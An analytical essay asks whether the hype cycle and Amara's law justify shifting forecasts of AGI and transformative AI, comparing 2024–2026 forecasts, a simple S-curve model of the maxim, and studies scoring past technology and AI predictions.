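# Hype cycles, Amara's law and the date of transformative AI

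## The two ideas and the AI forecasts they are applied to

The hype cycle and Amara's law are two popular generalisations about how people judge new technologies. The hype cycle, used by the American research and advisory company Gartner, is a curve of expectations over time. On this curve, interest in a technology rises sharply after some trigger, peaks, collapses into a trough of disillusionment and then climbs more gently to a plateau. Gartner's analysts regularly mark where they think particular technologies are on it. Amara's law, named after the American forecaster Roy Amara, is the maxim that people overestimate a technology's effect in the short run and underestimate it in the long run. Anyone who believes it discounts promises about the next few years and takes distant ones more seriously than most people do.

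Both ideas turn up whenever somebody names a near date for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is, roughly, AI that matches people across nearly all cognitive tasks. In March 2025 the writer Benjamin Todd argued that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, recalls that many people accused him of falling for the hype of AI company heads. The sceptic's argument usually runs like this: investors and the press have lost their heads over new technologies before, this is another bubble, so the date should move back by years or decades. The usual reply is that people called the internet hype too, its shares crashed, and it changed the economy anyway. Either speaker can quote Amara's law, the sceptic its first half and the believer its second. (Todd took another route and compared forecasts with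 events; he thinks most people had expected too little.)

The two speakers are each choosing a reference class, the set of past cases with which a forecaster compares a new one. They want a base rate from it, which is how often some outcome occurred in that set. As an invented example, if 20 technologies each drew a frenzy of investment and 6 of them did what their promoters had promised by the promised date, the base rate of delivery on time would be 30%, and a forecaster who knew nothing else would start there. A different set gives a different rate. The speaker who cites "the internet" is using a set of one, picked because it succeeded.

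A bubble is a rise in asset prices far above what later earnings justify, followed by a collapse. People use the word more broadly in these arguments. A company can be badly overpriced even if its engineers' predictions come true.

### What "arrival" means

Transformative AI is AI that changes the economy and society about as much as the industrial revolution did. Because it is defined by its effects, a system could qualify without much resembling a human mind. The term AGI refers to a system's abilities, and people use it to mean quite different things. Hastings-Woodhouse's *Why there’s so much disagreement about the timeline for advanced AI* quotes the definition used by OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT: "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work". Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has a more demanding definition. According to Free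 Press Journal's *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (2026), he means a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. He suggests a test that a machine able to do most paid work might still fail, in which the system is trained only on what people knew up to 1911 and has to derive general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915.

A timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach a stated level, usually given as a probability distribution over years. People tend to quote only its median, the year by which the forecaster thinks arrival is as likely as not. Two forecasters who both say 2035 may still disagree widely about how likely arrival is by 2028. Surveys also take a median across people, so "the median expert says 2050" means that half the experts gave 2050 or an earlier year.

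Even where everybody agrees on the definition, discussions of arrival conflate three dates: when a system can do something (capability), when many people or firms use it for that purpose (adoption), and when that use changes output or employment (economic effect). For example, a laboratory might have a model in 2028 that can do all of a bookkeeper's desk work. Firms might need until 2032 to buy it, connect it to their records and satisfy their auditors, and the employment figures for bookkeepers might not change until 2035. Each of the three years is a reasonable answer to "when did AI replace bookkeepers?" The blogger thezvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, gives a longer list of events that a timeline can refer to, including a particular capability, an impact in the physical world, and the point after which human decisions no longer make a practical difference.

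The hype cycle plots a fourth quantity, expectation, which is what people believe about a technology at a given moment. Expectation can fall while capability rises if people believed too much at first, so a prediction that AI will enter a trough does not imply that any system will be delayed. Amara's law compares expectation with effect. Most well-known AI forecasts are about capability, which is not directly part of either idea.

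### The forecasts in late 2026

*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports one of the more cautious forecasts. It comes from a standing panel of AI scientists, economists, policy specialists and superforecasters, people with excellent records in earlier forecasting tournaments. Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, panel members estimated how likely it was that, before 2100, more than half the panel would agree that AGI exists, and in which year that would happen if it did. To count as AGI, a system must be on sale, outperform the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, and cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour. The median expert gave an 80% probability and, if it happens, a median year of 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039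 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047.

That "if it did" is easy to lose when 2050 appears beside other people's dates. An 80% chance that it happens at all, times a 50% chance that it has happened by 2050, makes 40%. By 2065 the same sum gives 60%. The year at which the median expert would call AGI an even bet therefore lies somewhere in the late 2050s. (This is rough, since medians across a group do not multiply exactly.)

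The Institute also asked panellists to forecast AI's impact by 2040 on the Technological Richter Scale, which the statistician Nate Silver uses to grade technologies by their effect on society. Experts gave a 35% chance to level 8, which includes electricity, 24% to level 9, which includes agriculture, and 11% to level 10, which includes the rise of humans. Together, that is a 70% chance that AI's impact will be at least as large as electricity's by 2040, yet the median expert gave only about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039. They apparently expect very large effects from systems that fall short of the Institute's definition of AGI. Transformative AI probably belongs at level 8 or 9, so the panel's AGI date is far too late to use as its date for transformative AI.

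The wording of a question can affect a forecast more than the forecaster's beliefs about technology do. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article in the Hungarian financial outlet Portfolio, reports the latest survey by AI Impacts, which has surveyed AI researchers since 2016. AI Impacts collected the answers in December 2024 and published them in September 2026. The researchers gave a 50% chance of "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people, by 2042. They gave the same chance of machines being able to automate every occupation by 2098. These answers are hard to reconcile, because a machine that does every task better and more cheaply could presumably do every job. The survey team cannot fully explain the 56-year gap, though it thinks definitions and framing account for some of it. The sample also has weaknesses.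 About 10% of invited researchers replied, and staff of the leading AI companies are probably under-represented because those companies now publish less.

Metaculus, a website where volunteers post and revise forecasts, uses a stricter test. In *When will the first general AI system be devised*, Anthony (2020) asked its users in January 2020 when somebody would build, test and publicly announce such a system. A copy of the question under the same title on Manifold, another forecasting site, gives the criteria: one unified system must, among other tests, reliably pass a two-hour Turing test in which judges ask it hard questions and can exchange text, images and audio files with it. At the end of October 2025 the median answer on Metaculus was June 2033, with a range from October 2028 to June 2045. The date was September 2032 in a copy that Longterm Wiki fetched in mid-March 2026, and October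 2032 on Metaculus's own list in late July. The forecast for the site's easier question, on "weakly general AI", was 11 April 2028 in a March copy on Longterm Wiki and 23 August 2028 by late July.

The AI Futures Project, a small research group whose members wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, forecasts narrower and earlier milestones. The first is the Automated Coder, AI good enough at writing software that a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using it. In April 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that Daniel Kokotajlo, the group's director, had moved his median for this milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) described the three forecasters' timelines as only slightly shorter. On 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues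 (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they all now thought a Superhuman AI Researcher likely to arrive in 2027. This is, roughly, AI so good that a company would choose it alone over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. Eli Lifland's median for this milestone had been about 2030. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

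They moved mainly because of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR is a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, let it study internal data and interview staff over about 11 weeks. METR found that scores on Anthropic's version of a general capability index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, as The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports. METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues derived a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI from these figures. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had given a speed-up that large by November a probability of under 4%.

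Lifland and colleagues then extrapolated in several ways. Extending the recent growth of the models' "research taste", their skill at picking promising ideas, in a straight line gives a Superhuman AI Researcher in July or September 2027. Fitting an exponential to Anthropic employees' estimates of how much faster AI makes them gives mid-2028, though Lifland and colleagues allow that these estimates may be too optimistic. When they keep only the runs that match METR's finding, their full model gives a median of February 2027.

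There are good reasons to be less confident in this forecast than in the others. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so outsiders cannot check how much the conclusion depends on it. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* also points out that METR's estimate concerns "well specified tasks". In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam finds from data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI in their own work that the tasks it completes there are much shorter than the forecasts imply. He adds that the length of task that AI finished 80% of the time at OpenAI grew far more slowly from June to October than either *AI 2027* or METR's trend would predict. He uses little Anthropic data because Anthropic has not published the same kind. Both findings could be right if scores on well specified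 tasks are rising quickly while performance on messier work lags.

The forecast also assumes that nobody deliberately slows development, at a time when Anthropic's chief executive was asking the industry to slow down. Someone who thinks a slowdown is likely should expect a later date. Even the sympathetic thezvi puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) describes the most alarming predictions, of catastrophe within months, as outliers even among people who worry about AI catastrophe.

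Heads of laboratories, who have a commercial interest in being believed, also give near dates. Hassabis said in October 2026 that he expected AGI in two to three years, and earlier that year he had said three to five. Dario Amodei of Anthropic spoke in January 2025 of AI "better than almost all humans at almost all tasks" within two to three years, so his window closes in January 2028. OpenAI has set a target of March 2028 for a model that can do AI research. Some forecasts come with no definition. Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, notes that the investor Nathan Benaich's annual *State of AI Report* ended its list of predictions on 8 October with "AGI 2027", without defining what would count as AGI.

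| Forecaster and date of forecast | What has to exist | Year |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 (Lifland and colleagues) | AI that a company would prefer to the best human researchers | 2027, without a deliberate slowdown |
| Hassabis, October 2026 (Free Press Journal) | The full range of human cognitive abilities | 2028 or 2029 |
| Metaculus users, March 2026 (Longterm Wiki) | One publicly announced system that passes a set of hard tests | 2032 |
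| AI researchers, December 2024 (Portfolio) | Machines better and cheaper at every task | 2042 |
| Expert panel, April–May 2026 (Forecasting Research Institute) | A system on sale that beats top professionals in all desk jobs | 2050, if it happens before 2100 |
| AI researchers, December 2024 (Portfolio) | Machines able to automate every occupation | 2098 |

This spread comes partly from disagreement about AI and partly from the forecasts dating different events. The AI Futures Project's researcher could exist inside one company for months before the public heard of it, whereas the Institute's AGI needs a product, a price and the agreement of a majority of the panel. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review of forecasts by five kinds of expert, concludes that every group has shortened its estimates in recent years and that none of the forecasts looks especially reliable. A reader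 who picks one of these dates anyway still has to decide whether the hype cycle and Amara's law, which hold that people tend to expect too much of a new technology at first and too little later, are a reason to move it, and if so, in which direction and by how many years.

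## Amara's law: what it claims and what it leaves unspecified

### Where the maxim comes from

Roy Amara (1925–2007) was an American engineer who became a professional forecaster. According to *Roy Amara, forecaster, RIP* (2008), a colleague's obituary on Boing Boing, he joined the Stanford Research Institute in 1952 and left in 1970 to become president of the Institute for the Future, a non-profit that helps companies and governments think about the long term. There he started its Ten-Year Forecast, which was still running when he died. The obituary opens with his maxim but gives no date or occasion for it.

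J.C.R. Licklider, an American psychologist and a pioneer of interactive computing, had already made much the same claim in 1965. He wrote in *Libraries of the Future* that people overestimate what they can do in one year and underestimate what they can do in five or ten. He called this "a modern maxim", so presumably he didn't coin it. Futility Closet's *Amara's Law* sets his sentence beside Amara's, which it dates to 1978 without naming a document. That date is unconfirmed, but Amara did publish a report that year called *Toward Understanding the Social Impact of Computers*, which would be a sensible place to look.

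Matt Ridley's 2017 newspaper column *We overestimate the impact of innovation in the short term but…* includes an account of the law's origins by Paul Saffo, a forecaster who worked under Amara from 1984. Saffo says Amara had the idea long before they met, and expects that it first appeared in a report from the 1960s or perhaps the 1970s. Amara regarded it as a rule of thumb that anyone could see for themselves, and disliked having a "law" named after him. Saffo traces vaguer versions back to the early 1900s. He also points to Everett Rogers, who coined the term "early adopters" and wrote in the early 1960s about the lag between expectation and diffusion, the spread of a technology through its users. In Saffo's view, Amara's contribution was to state the point crisply and apply it to business forecasting.

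The name had caught on by June 2001, when Richard Dalton of the Institute for the Future wrote to a newsletter that had credited the line to Saffo. In his email, forwarded to a mailing list in *Amara's law* (Atkins, 2001), Dalton conceded that Amara's colleagues disagreed about the exact wording.

Versions of the saying differ in their subject and time span. Licklider's concerns what people can do, while Amara's concerns the effect of a technology and gives no years. Bill Gates's 1996 version, reproduced in the quotation collection WIST (2023), compares the next two years with the next ten. Farnam Street's *Gates' Law* starts from a version about what individuals achieve in one year and in ten, and notes that people also credit the saying to Arthur C. Clarke, Peter Drucker and the motivational speaker Tony Robbins.

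### The law as two curves

A simple model makes the claim precise. Let t be the number of years since a technology appeared, and measure its effect as a percentage of the effect it will eventually have. Suppose people expect the effect to build up steadily, by a percentage points a year:

E(t) = at

Suppose also that the actual effect follows an S-curve, which rises slowly, then quickly, and then levels off:

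S(t) = 100 / (1 + exp(−k(t − m)))

Here m is the year in which the effect reaches half its final size, and k is the growth rate, which sets the curve's steepness. Amara's law then means that the line starts above the curve and ends up below it. They cross when the actual effect overtakes what people had expected.

In a hypothetical example, people expect a technology's effect after t years to be at, while its actual effect is 100 / (1 + exp(−k(t − m))). With k = 0.3, m = 20 and a = 1.216, both are about 18.2 in year 15, so the curves cross there. The value of a was chosen to produce this crossover. If diffusion is twice as fast, with k = 0.6 and m = 10, and expectations stay the same, the crossover falls to about 5.7 years.

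| Year | Expected effect | Actual effect, slower diffusion | Actual effect, faster diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6.1 | 1.1 | 4.7 |
| 10 | 12.2 | 4.7 | 50 |
| 15 | 18.2 | 18.2 | 95.3 |
| 20 | 24.3 | 50 | 99.8 |
| 30 | 36.5 | 95.3 | 100 |

Amara's law holds for both technologies, but a forecast of the effect in year 10 was 2.6 times too high for the slower one and four times too low for the faster one. The law therefore can't give a date without a growth rate, and AI forecasters disagree about that rate. Those who think AI will soon do much of its own research expect fast growth, while those who think firms will need decades to reorganise around it expect slow growth. Both views are consistent with Amara's law.

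One could try to settle the growth rate from history. In *InfoWorld Futures Project Interview* (Adler, 1997), Saffo repeated an old cowboy's rule, "never mistake a clear view for a short distance", and said that the way people adopt technologies had not changed substantially in four centuries. If he is right, a forecaster should give AI much the same growth rate as earlier technologies. But he offered no measurements, and he holds that technology only makes changes possible, while people's response to it drives them. His argument is therefore weakest for an AI company that uses its own models for its own research, because very few people need to choose to adopt anything.

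The crossover also depends on the slope of expectations, a. With the slower curve, it happens only if a is between about 0.2 and 3.3. Below that range, people expect too little from the start. Above it, the actual effect never catches up with expectations, because a slope of 3.3 means people expect the full effect within about 30 years, when the curve has reached only 95%. A technology can thus be very useful in the end and still fall short of expectations at every date along the way.

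Linear thinking can explain why people underestimate a technology's later effects, but not why they overestimate its early ones. Farnam Street quotes the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who attributes both errors to an "intuitive linear" view of progress, which he contrasts with the exponential growth he finds in the history of technology. But if people projected the current rate of progress forward, their line would touch an accelerating curve today and lie below it from then on. To produce the early overestimate, the line has to be steeper than current progress, about 16 times steeper at the start in the slower example. Something else, such as excitement or salesmanship, has to account for the difference.

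In the same model, errors about size are also errors about dates. People who expect the slower technology to reach 12.2% of its final effect in year 10 see it happen in about year 13.4, while those who expect 36.5% in year 30 see it in year 18. Small effects arrive later than forecast and large ones earlier. Transformative AI is a very large effect by definition, so this would suggest that forecasts put it too late, but only if people's line of expected effects is as shallow as the one in the example. If they expect a transformation within a decade, their line is far too steep for that conclusion to follow.

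### Ridley's fifteen years and the start of the clock

Ridley reckons that people expect too much of an innovation in its first ten years and too little in its first 20, and get it about right at 15. He does not derive these figures from data, but illustrates the pattern with several cases that fit them loosely.

For the internet, he counts from William Gibson's 1984 novel *Neuromancer*, which imagined a worldwide network of computers. Fifteen years later, he says, that vision looked "a bit overrated" because the dot-com bubble was bursting, though expectations should have been about right by then. He also quotes the economist Paul Krugman, who predicted in 1998 that the internet would matter no more to the economy than the fax machine. So in about year 15 investors were expecting far too much and Krugman far too little, and whether "people" had it right depends on whose opinion counts.

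The other cases raise similar problems. Ridley dates the steam locomotive from Richard Trevithick's machine of 1802 and reports that most people had dismissed the idea by 1814. This fits a trough before year 15 but does not show that opinion was about right in 1817. He dates electricity from 1885, when inventors had perfected the main components, but factories changed only in the following century. He dates the human genome from the first draft of the sequence, in 2000. A prototype, a set of finished components, a scientific result and a novel are different kinds of starting point, and a forecaster who can choose among them after the event can move the crossover by decades.

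AI makes the choice harder still. Ridley himself observes that neural networks have existed in rudimentary form since the 1960s. Four dates have some claim to be the beginning:

| Start | Event | Crossover after 15 years | What the rule implies about expectations for 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1956 | The Dartmouth workshop, which established AI as a field | 1971 | Far too low (year 74) |
| 2012 | A neural network won a leading image-recognition contest by a wide margin | 2027 | Somewhat too low (year 18) |
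| 2017 | Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models | 2032 | Somewhat too high (year 13) |
| 2022 | OpenAI released ChatGPT | 2037 | Too high (year 8) |

The 1956 date is the easiest to reject because it treats everything from early checkers programs to ChatGPT as one technology, which is like dating the electric motor from the first battery. The choice among the other three depends on whether the forecaster means deep learning, large language models or chatbots that the public can use. A sceptic who starts in 2022 concludes that today's hopes for 2030 are inflated, and an optimist who starts in 2012 concludes the opposite. The 15-year interval is not fixed either. Counting the 5.7 years of the faster example from ChatGPT's release puts the crossover in mid-2028.

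It is also unclear when Ridley's 15 years begin. In his column they seem to run from the innovation. In his book *How Innovation Works*, as quoted in notes by Zender, people get it about right "looking fifteen years ahead", which suggests that the years run from the date of the forecast. On that reading, nobody needs a start date for AI. A forecast made in 2026 would be too high for any year up to 2036 and about right for 2041.

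Licklider and Gates also measured from the present, but they disagree with Ridley about the next ten years. Metaculus users expect the first general AI system in October 2032, about six years away. That date is probably too late if people expect too little of the next five or ten years, as Licklider's maxim holds, but probably too early if they expect too much of the next ten, as Ridley's rule holds.

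### Frictions and complements

If the pattern is real, it should have a cause, and the economist Shane Greenstein proposes one for each half of it in his 2026 Digitopoly column *Amara's Law*. He argues that early expectations run too high because engineers underestimate ordinary economic friction. A better product still has to get through procurement, compatibility checks, training and resistance from staff who have their own routines. His example is VideaHealth, whose software finds cavities in dental X-rays. Dentists did not mind the help, but they bought the software for its coloured overlay, which they could show to patients who were reluctant to have a filling. The company learned this only by working with dentists.

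Greenstein attributes the later underestimate to what others build around the technology. Thousands of firms experiment at once, copy what works and develop complementary products, and no single planner could know in advance what they will find. His best example is digital music. The MP3 format solved the technical problem of moving songs across networks, and the file-sharing service Napster showed that people wanted to get music that way, but a legal business lacked the licences and payment systems it needed. An observer of the lawsuits and falling revenues could reasonably have concluded that the effect on the industry had been exaggerated. Over the next two decades, the iPod, the iTunes store, smartphones and subscription streaming changed how people produce, find and pay for music.

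In the model, friction moves the curve to the right. A five-year delay, from m = 20 to m = 25, moves the crossover from year 15 to about year 21.5. Complementary inventions raise the ceiling. If they double the eventual effect and expectations stay the same, the crossover comes at year 11.3. Greenstein's two causes therefore move the crossover in opposite directions, and he does not estimate the size of either.

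His account is plausible, and more useful than a bare maxim because one can look for frictions in a particular case. But he picked his examples, digital music and the commercial internet, knowing how they had turned out. They leave out the many technologies that meet friction and never attract complementary inventions. He also applies the argument to large language models, noting that OpenAI's models did not work right away in 2019 or 2020 and needed repeated revision with test users to reach the product of November 2022. He says only that their long-run effect will depend on how firms reorganise around them and what new kinds of work emerge, which in his view nobody can forecast.

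### What a test would need

Amara's law doesn't specify how to measure a technology's effect. "Effect" could mean output, employment, company revenue or the share of people who use something, and a technology can exceed expectations on one of these while it disappoints on another. Even with a single measure, the size of an error depends on whether it is calculated as a ratio or a difference. In the slower example, people overestimate the effect by a factor of 2.6 in year 10 and underestimate it by the same factor in year 30, but the first error is 7 percentage points and the second is 59.

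The law also doesn't give the size of the error, which a forecaster needs to correct a date. An error of two years and an error of thirty both satisfy it. In *Timing Technology*, the essayist Gwern describes reading an old book about the MIT Media Lab and being struck by how many people had been right about what would happen but wrong by a few years about when. Some had moved too early and others too late, so the direction of the error varied too.

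The law also has no condition for failure. If a technology disappoints, a believer can say that the long run has not arrived yet. Concorde carried passengers faster than sound from 1976 to 2003, and no airline has offered supersonic flights since. People seem to have overestimated this technology in the long run, but without an end date for the long run, nobody can count it against the law. *The Perils of Prediction* argues that forty years before the internet and the personal computer became commonplace, people had not underestimated them, because they had made no estimate at all. If absent forecasts count as low ones, almost any successful invention will confirm the law. The chapter also restates the law with dates, saying that in 2010 people will overestimate what their new technology will do by 2015, and in 2040 they will find that they had underestimated its reach. Anyone who wants to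 score old forecasts first has to choose such dates, a measure, and a group of people whose expectations count.

People did forecast AI. In *Man Computer Symbiosis* (1960), Licklider reported an Air Force study group's estimate that machines would be able to do much thinking of military significance on their own by 1980. This 20-year forecast was almost certainly too early, although every version of Amara's law that specifies time spans implies that people expect too little over 20 years. A single miss is only weak evidence against the law. Licklider was more careful than the study group, and wrote that the 15 years he expected people and computers to spend working in partnership "may be 10 or 500".

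The Air Force estimate, like most current AI forecasts, was about a capability, whereas Amara's law is about the effects of a technology that already exists in some form. If an AI company builds a system in 2027 that it prefers to the best human researchers, someone who believes Amara's law should expect the public to overestimate what that system will do to the economy by 2029, and perhaps to underestimate what it will do by 2050. The law gives no reason to expect the system earlier or later than 2027.

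## Do scored forecasts err in the way Amara's law says?

Under Amara's law, forecasts that look a few years ahead should mostly miss by being too optimistic, and forecasts that look 15 or 20 years ahead should mostly miss by being too pessimistic. Testing this requires recording which way each forecast missed. A dated forecast is too optimistic if the event happens after the date or never, and too pessimistic if it happens before. Few studies of old forecasts record this. Most report only the share that came true, and a success rate of 40% is as compatible with the law as with its opposite.

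### Old technology forecasts

In *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013) found that past forecasters were as likely to overestimate how long an event would take as to underestimate it. Of the nine forecast attributes they examined, only the forecasting method and the time horizon had a statistically significant influence on accuracy.

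*Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) describes the scoring rule. A forecast succeeded if the event happened within 30% of the horizon on either side of the forecast year, where the horizon is the time between making the forecast and that year. For example, a forecast made in 2000 for 2010 succeeded if the event happened between 2007 and 2013. By this rule, 38–39% of forecasts succeeded at horizons of up to ten years, and 14% at 11 years or more.

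The even split between early and late errors doesn't refute Amara's law, because it combines all horizons and the law says that the direction of error reverses as the horizon grows. If every missed short forecast were too early and every missed long one too late, a sample with equal numbers of both would also split evenly. According to Kott and Perconti, Fye and colleagues dropped forecasts with horizons above 20 years as outliers, though the long-run half of the law should be easiest to see in those forecasts. The even split does count against a general tendency to expect technologies too early, which is what many people mean when they cite the law against a forecast.

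The best-known list of longer-horizon forecasts comes from *The Year 2000*, a 1967 book by the futurologists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener. According to Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), the book drew together five years of work at the Hudson Institute, Kahn's think tank. It named 100 technical innovations that they considered very likely in the last third of the century. Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, had a panel of technologists and futurists rate them. The panel judged fewer than half to be good and timely, and Albright reports that more than 55% had not occurred by the end of the century. About 80% of the forecasts about computers and communications were correct, while every other field came in below about 50%. Albright explains that computing capabilities were already rising and costs falling steadily by 1967, so forecasters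 could extend the trend.

The panel scored the accuracy of forecasts, not the direction of their errors, but forecasting an innovation that failed to appear in 33 years is an optimistic error by definition. Amara's law predicts that forecasts over such a long period will be too pessimistic. The British economist Kay (1998) reached a similar view without scores in *The future is not what it used to be*. He argued that anyone in 1966 who had projected the past pace of change in materials, transport, pharmacology and lifestyles would have expected far more than happened, as the Hudson Institute did. They would have expected too little only in electronics.

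This fits poorly with Kurzweil's explanation of the law, which is that people expect too little because they extend today's rate of progress in a straight line. In transport and materials, extending the existing rate led to forecasts that were too high. Kay also noted that automated grocery stores were technically feasible but people did not want them, so some of the misses were errors about adoption, not capability.

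Kott and Perconti, both of the US Army Research Laboratory, scored 81 forecasts of what land warfare would be like in 2020. The forecasts came from five publications dated 1991 to 2000, including a think-tank report, a magazine article and an adventure novel by an army intelligence officer. Ten senior army scientists rated each forecast from 0 to 1. A forecast could get full marks only if someone, in any country, had built the system and had qualified it in tests, put it on sale, or used it, even experimentally. The average score was 0.76. Forecasts about sensing, cyber warfare and command systems averaged 0.87, compared with 0.65 for weapons, armour and vehicles.

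Under this rule, a system that arrived in 2005 gets the same score as one that arrived in 2019. If the forecast dated from 1995, it was 15 years too pessimistic about the 2005 system, and Fye and colleagues would have scored it as a failure. This probably explains part of the gap between their 14% and Kott and Perconti's 0.76. Kott and Perconti also deleted the forecasters' caveats, turning "it is possible, if research succeeds" into a flat assertion, which if anything lowered the scores.

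Kott and Perconti also describe two smaller studies. In 1981 a group of forecasters considered 18 scenarios for mental health care and predicted that nine would happen and nine would not. Thirty years later, 13 of the 18 predictions had proved right, compared with the nine expected on average from coin-flipping. TechCast, a long-running forecasting project, predicts the year in which a technology will reach 30% adoption in industrialised countries, and reports an average error of "+3/-1 years" at ten-year horizons. Kott and Perconti do not define the plus sign, but if it means late, adoption lags somewhat behind the forecasts.

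| Study | Sample | Horizon | What counted as success | Result | Direction of the errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fye and colleagues | Published technology forecasts | Mostly under 20 years | Event within 30% of the horizon either side of the date | 38–39% up to 10 years, 14% beyond | Even split, all horizons together |
| Albright | 100 innovations from 1967 | 33 years | Panel's judgement that the forecast was good and timely | Under 50%; about 80% in computing and communications | Not scored, but most innovations on the list had not occurred |
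| Kott and Perconti | 81 military forecasts from the 1990s | 20–30 years | System tested, on sale or in use by 2020 | 0.76 on average | Not scored; early arrivals count as successes |

Scoring a list of predictions is also a poor way to catch underestimates, because a technology that nobody predicted is not on the list. Kott and Perconti call the failure to count such omissions a profound limitation, common to the whole literature. It is hard to fix, because counting every unforeseen invention as an underestimate would bias the test toward finding underestimates. The older studies are therefore better evidence about whether long-range forecasts expected too much, as Kahn and Wiener's did outside computing, than about whether they expected too little.

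### Dated predictions about AI

Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala collected 95 dated predictions of human-level AI for their 2012 paper *How We're Predicting AI – or Failing To*. Over a third put it 15 to 25 years away, the most common range. They also reported that experts' predictions were indistinguishable from those of non-experts and from past predictions that had failed. AI Impacts later found that the similarity between experts and non-experts resulted from a spreadsheet error, and Armstrong and Sotala agreed. In AI Impacts' corrected data, people working specifically on AGI gave earlier dates than other AI researchers did. The tendency to predict human-level AI in about 20 years largely remained after the correction.

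That habit is evidence of where people place the date, but only weak evidence of how they err. Until human-level AI arrives, the only predictions anyone can score are those whose dates have passed, and all of them are too early, however good the forecasters are. These misses are still some evidence against the law's claim that people underestimate long-run effects. Someone who in 1970 expected human-level AI by 1990 was too early by more than 35 years.

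The roboticist Rodney Brooks, a former director of MIT's Computer Science and Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, applied the law to AI, then published dated predictions and scored them every year, which is unusual. His 2017 essay in MIT Technology Review, *The Seven Deadly Sins of AI Predictions*, begins with the law and illustrates it with GPS. The first satellites went up in 1978, the programme was nearly cancelled several times in the 1980s, and the US military first used it for its intended purpose in 1991. Phones, farms and power grids now depend on it. Brooks wrote that people had overestimated AI in the 1960s and the 1980s and were doing so again, but were probably underestimating its long-term prospects. He expected a slow path mainly because factories and households keep equipment for decades, which slows deployment.

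His judgement of AI capability has been less accurate. He called the success of deep learning an isolated event, and wrote that a computer able to label a photograph of people playing Frisbee had no chance of answering whether a person can eat a Frisbee. Ordinary chatbots now answer that kind of question.

On 1 January 2018 Brooks published predictions about self-driving cars, AI and robotics, and human spaceflight. He dated them using "no earlier than" a year, "by" a year, or "not in my lifetime" (not before 2050). In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) concluded that they had held up well but that "overall I was a little too optimistic", although many readers in 2018 had thought him very pessimistic. He had predicted that the next big thing in AI would emerge no earlier than 2023 and by 2027. He counts large language models as having met that date, but admits that he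 had no idea what the big thing would be.

By mid-2026, Brooks had settled all of his 2018 predictions dated before 2030 (*House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, 2026). He had predicted that electric cars would reach 30% of US car sales no earlier than 2027, and their share in 2025 was under 8.5%. He had also predicted that driverless taxis would operate in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities no earlier than 2028. Waymo, the market leader, served five major cities in 2025 and was aiming for ten in 2026. He now calls his dates for people on Mars, no earlier than 2032 and 2036, "wildly optimistic".

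Most of these are weak tests because a "no earlier than" prediction cannot be marked wrong for being too optimistic. Electric cars could stay at 8% for another 20 years and Brooks's 2027 prediction would still count as right. He is also the only judge, and he has had to adjust definitions, for example by accepting taxis that a remote human can instruct. His remarks on the size of the misses are more informative than the count of correct answers. He deliberately discounted the hype, yet progress on robots, cars and Mars landings was still slower than he expected. SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket surprised him in the other direction. It had flown 46 times when he wrote his predictions and 582 times by January 2026, but he had made no prediction about it.

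Brooks's explanation is that research, hype, deployment and economic change run at different speeds, and that people switch between them when they name a date. He writes in *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment* that getting a new research idea to a solid laboratory demonstration alone takes ten to twenty years. If he is right, people can estimate capability accurately and still overestimate short-run adoption.

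### AI forecasts from 2022 to 2025

More recent forecasts are easier to score because they concern published numbers. In a 2022 tournament on existential risk, 169 domain experts and superforecasters answered 172 questions, of which 38 now have known outcomes. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that language models did much better than the participants had expected on three standard tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading. AI systems also reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, which experts had given an 8.6% chance and superforecasters 2.3%. Across these four questions, experts gave what happened an average probability of 24.6%, and superforecasters 9.7%.

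Participants in the same tournament expected too much of climate technology. Machines that capture carbon dioxide directly from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes in 2024, while the median forecasts were 0.32 million from superforecasters and 0.60 million from experts. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram, while superforecasters had expected $4.50 and experts $3.50. So over two or three years, participants in this one tournament underestimated progress in software and overestimated it in industrial plant. There were only four AI questions, and they were not independent, since one unexpectedly rapid improvement in language models would explain all four misses. Individual forecasters also failed to beat an algorithm that extended the current trend.

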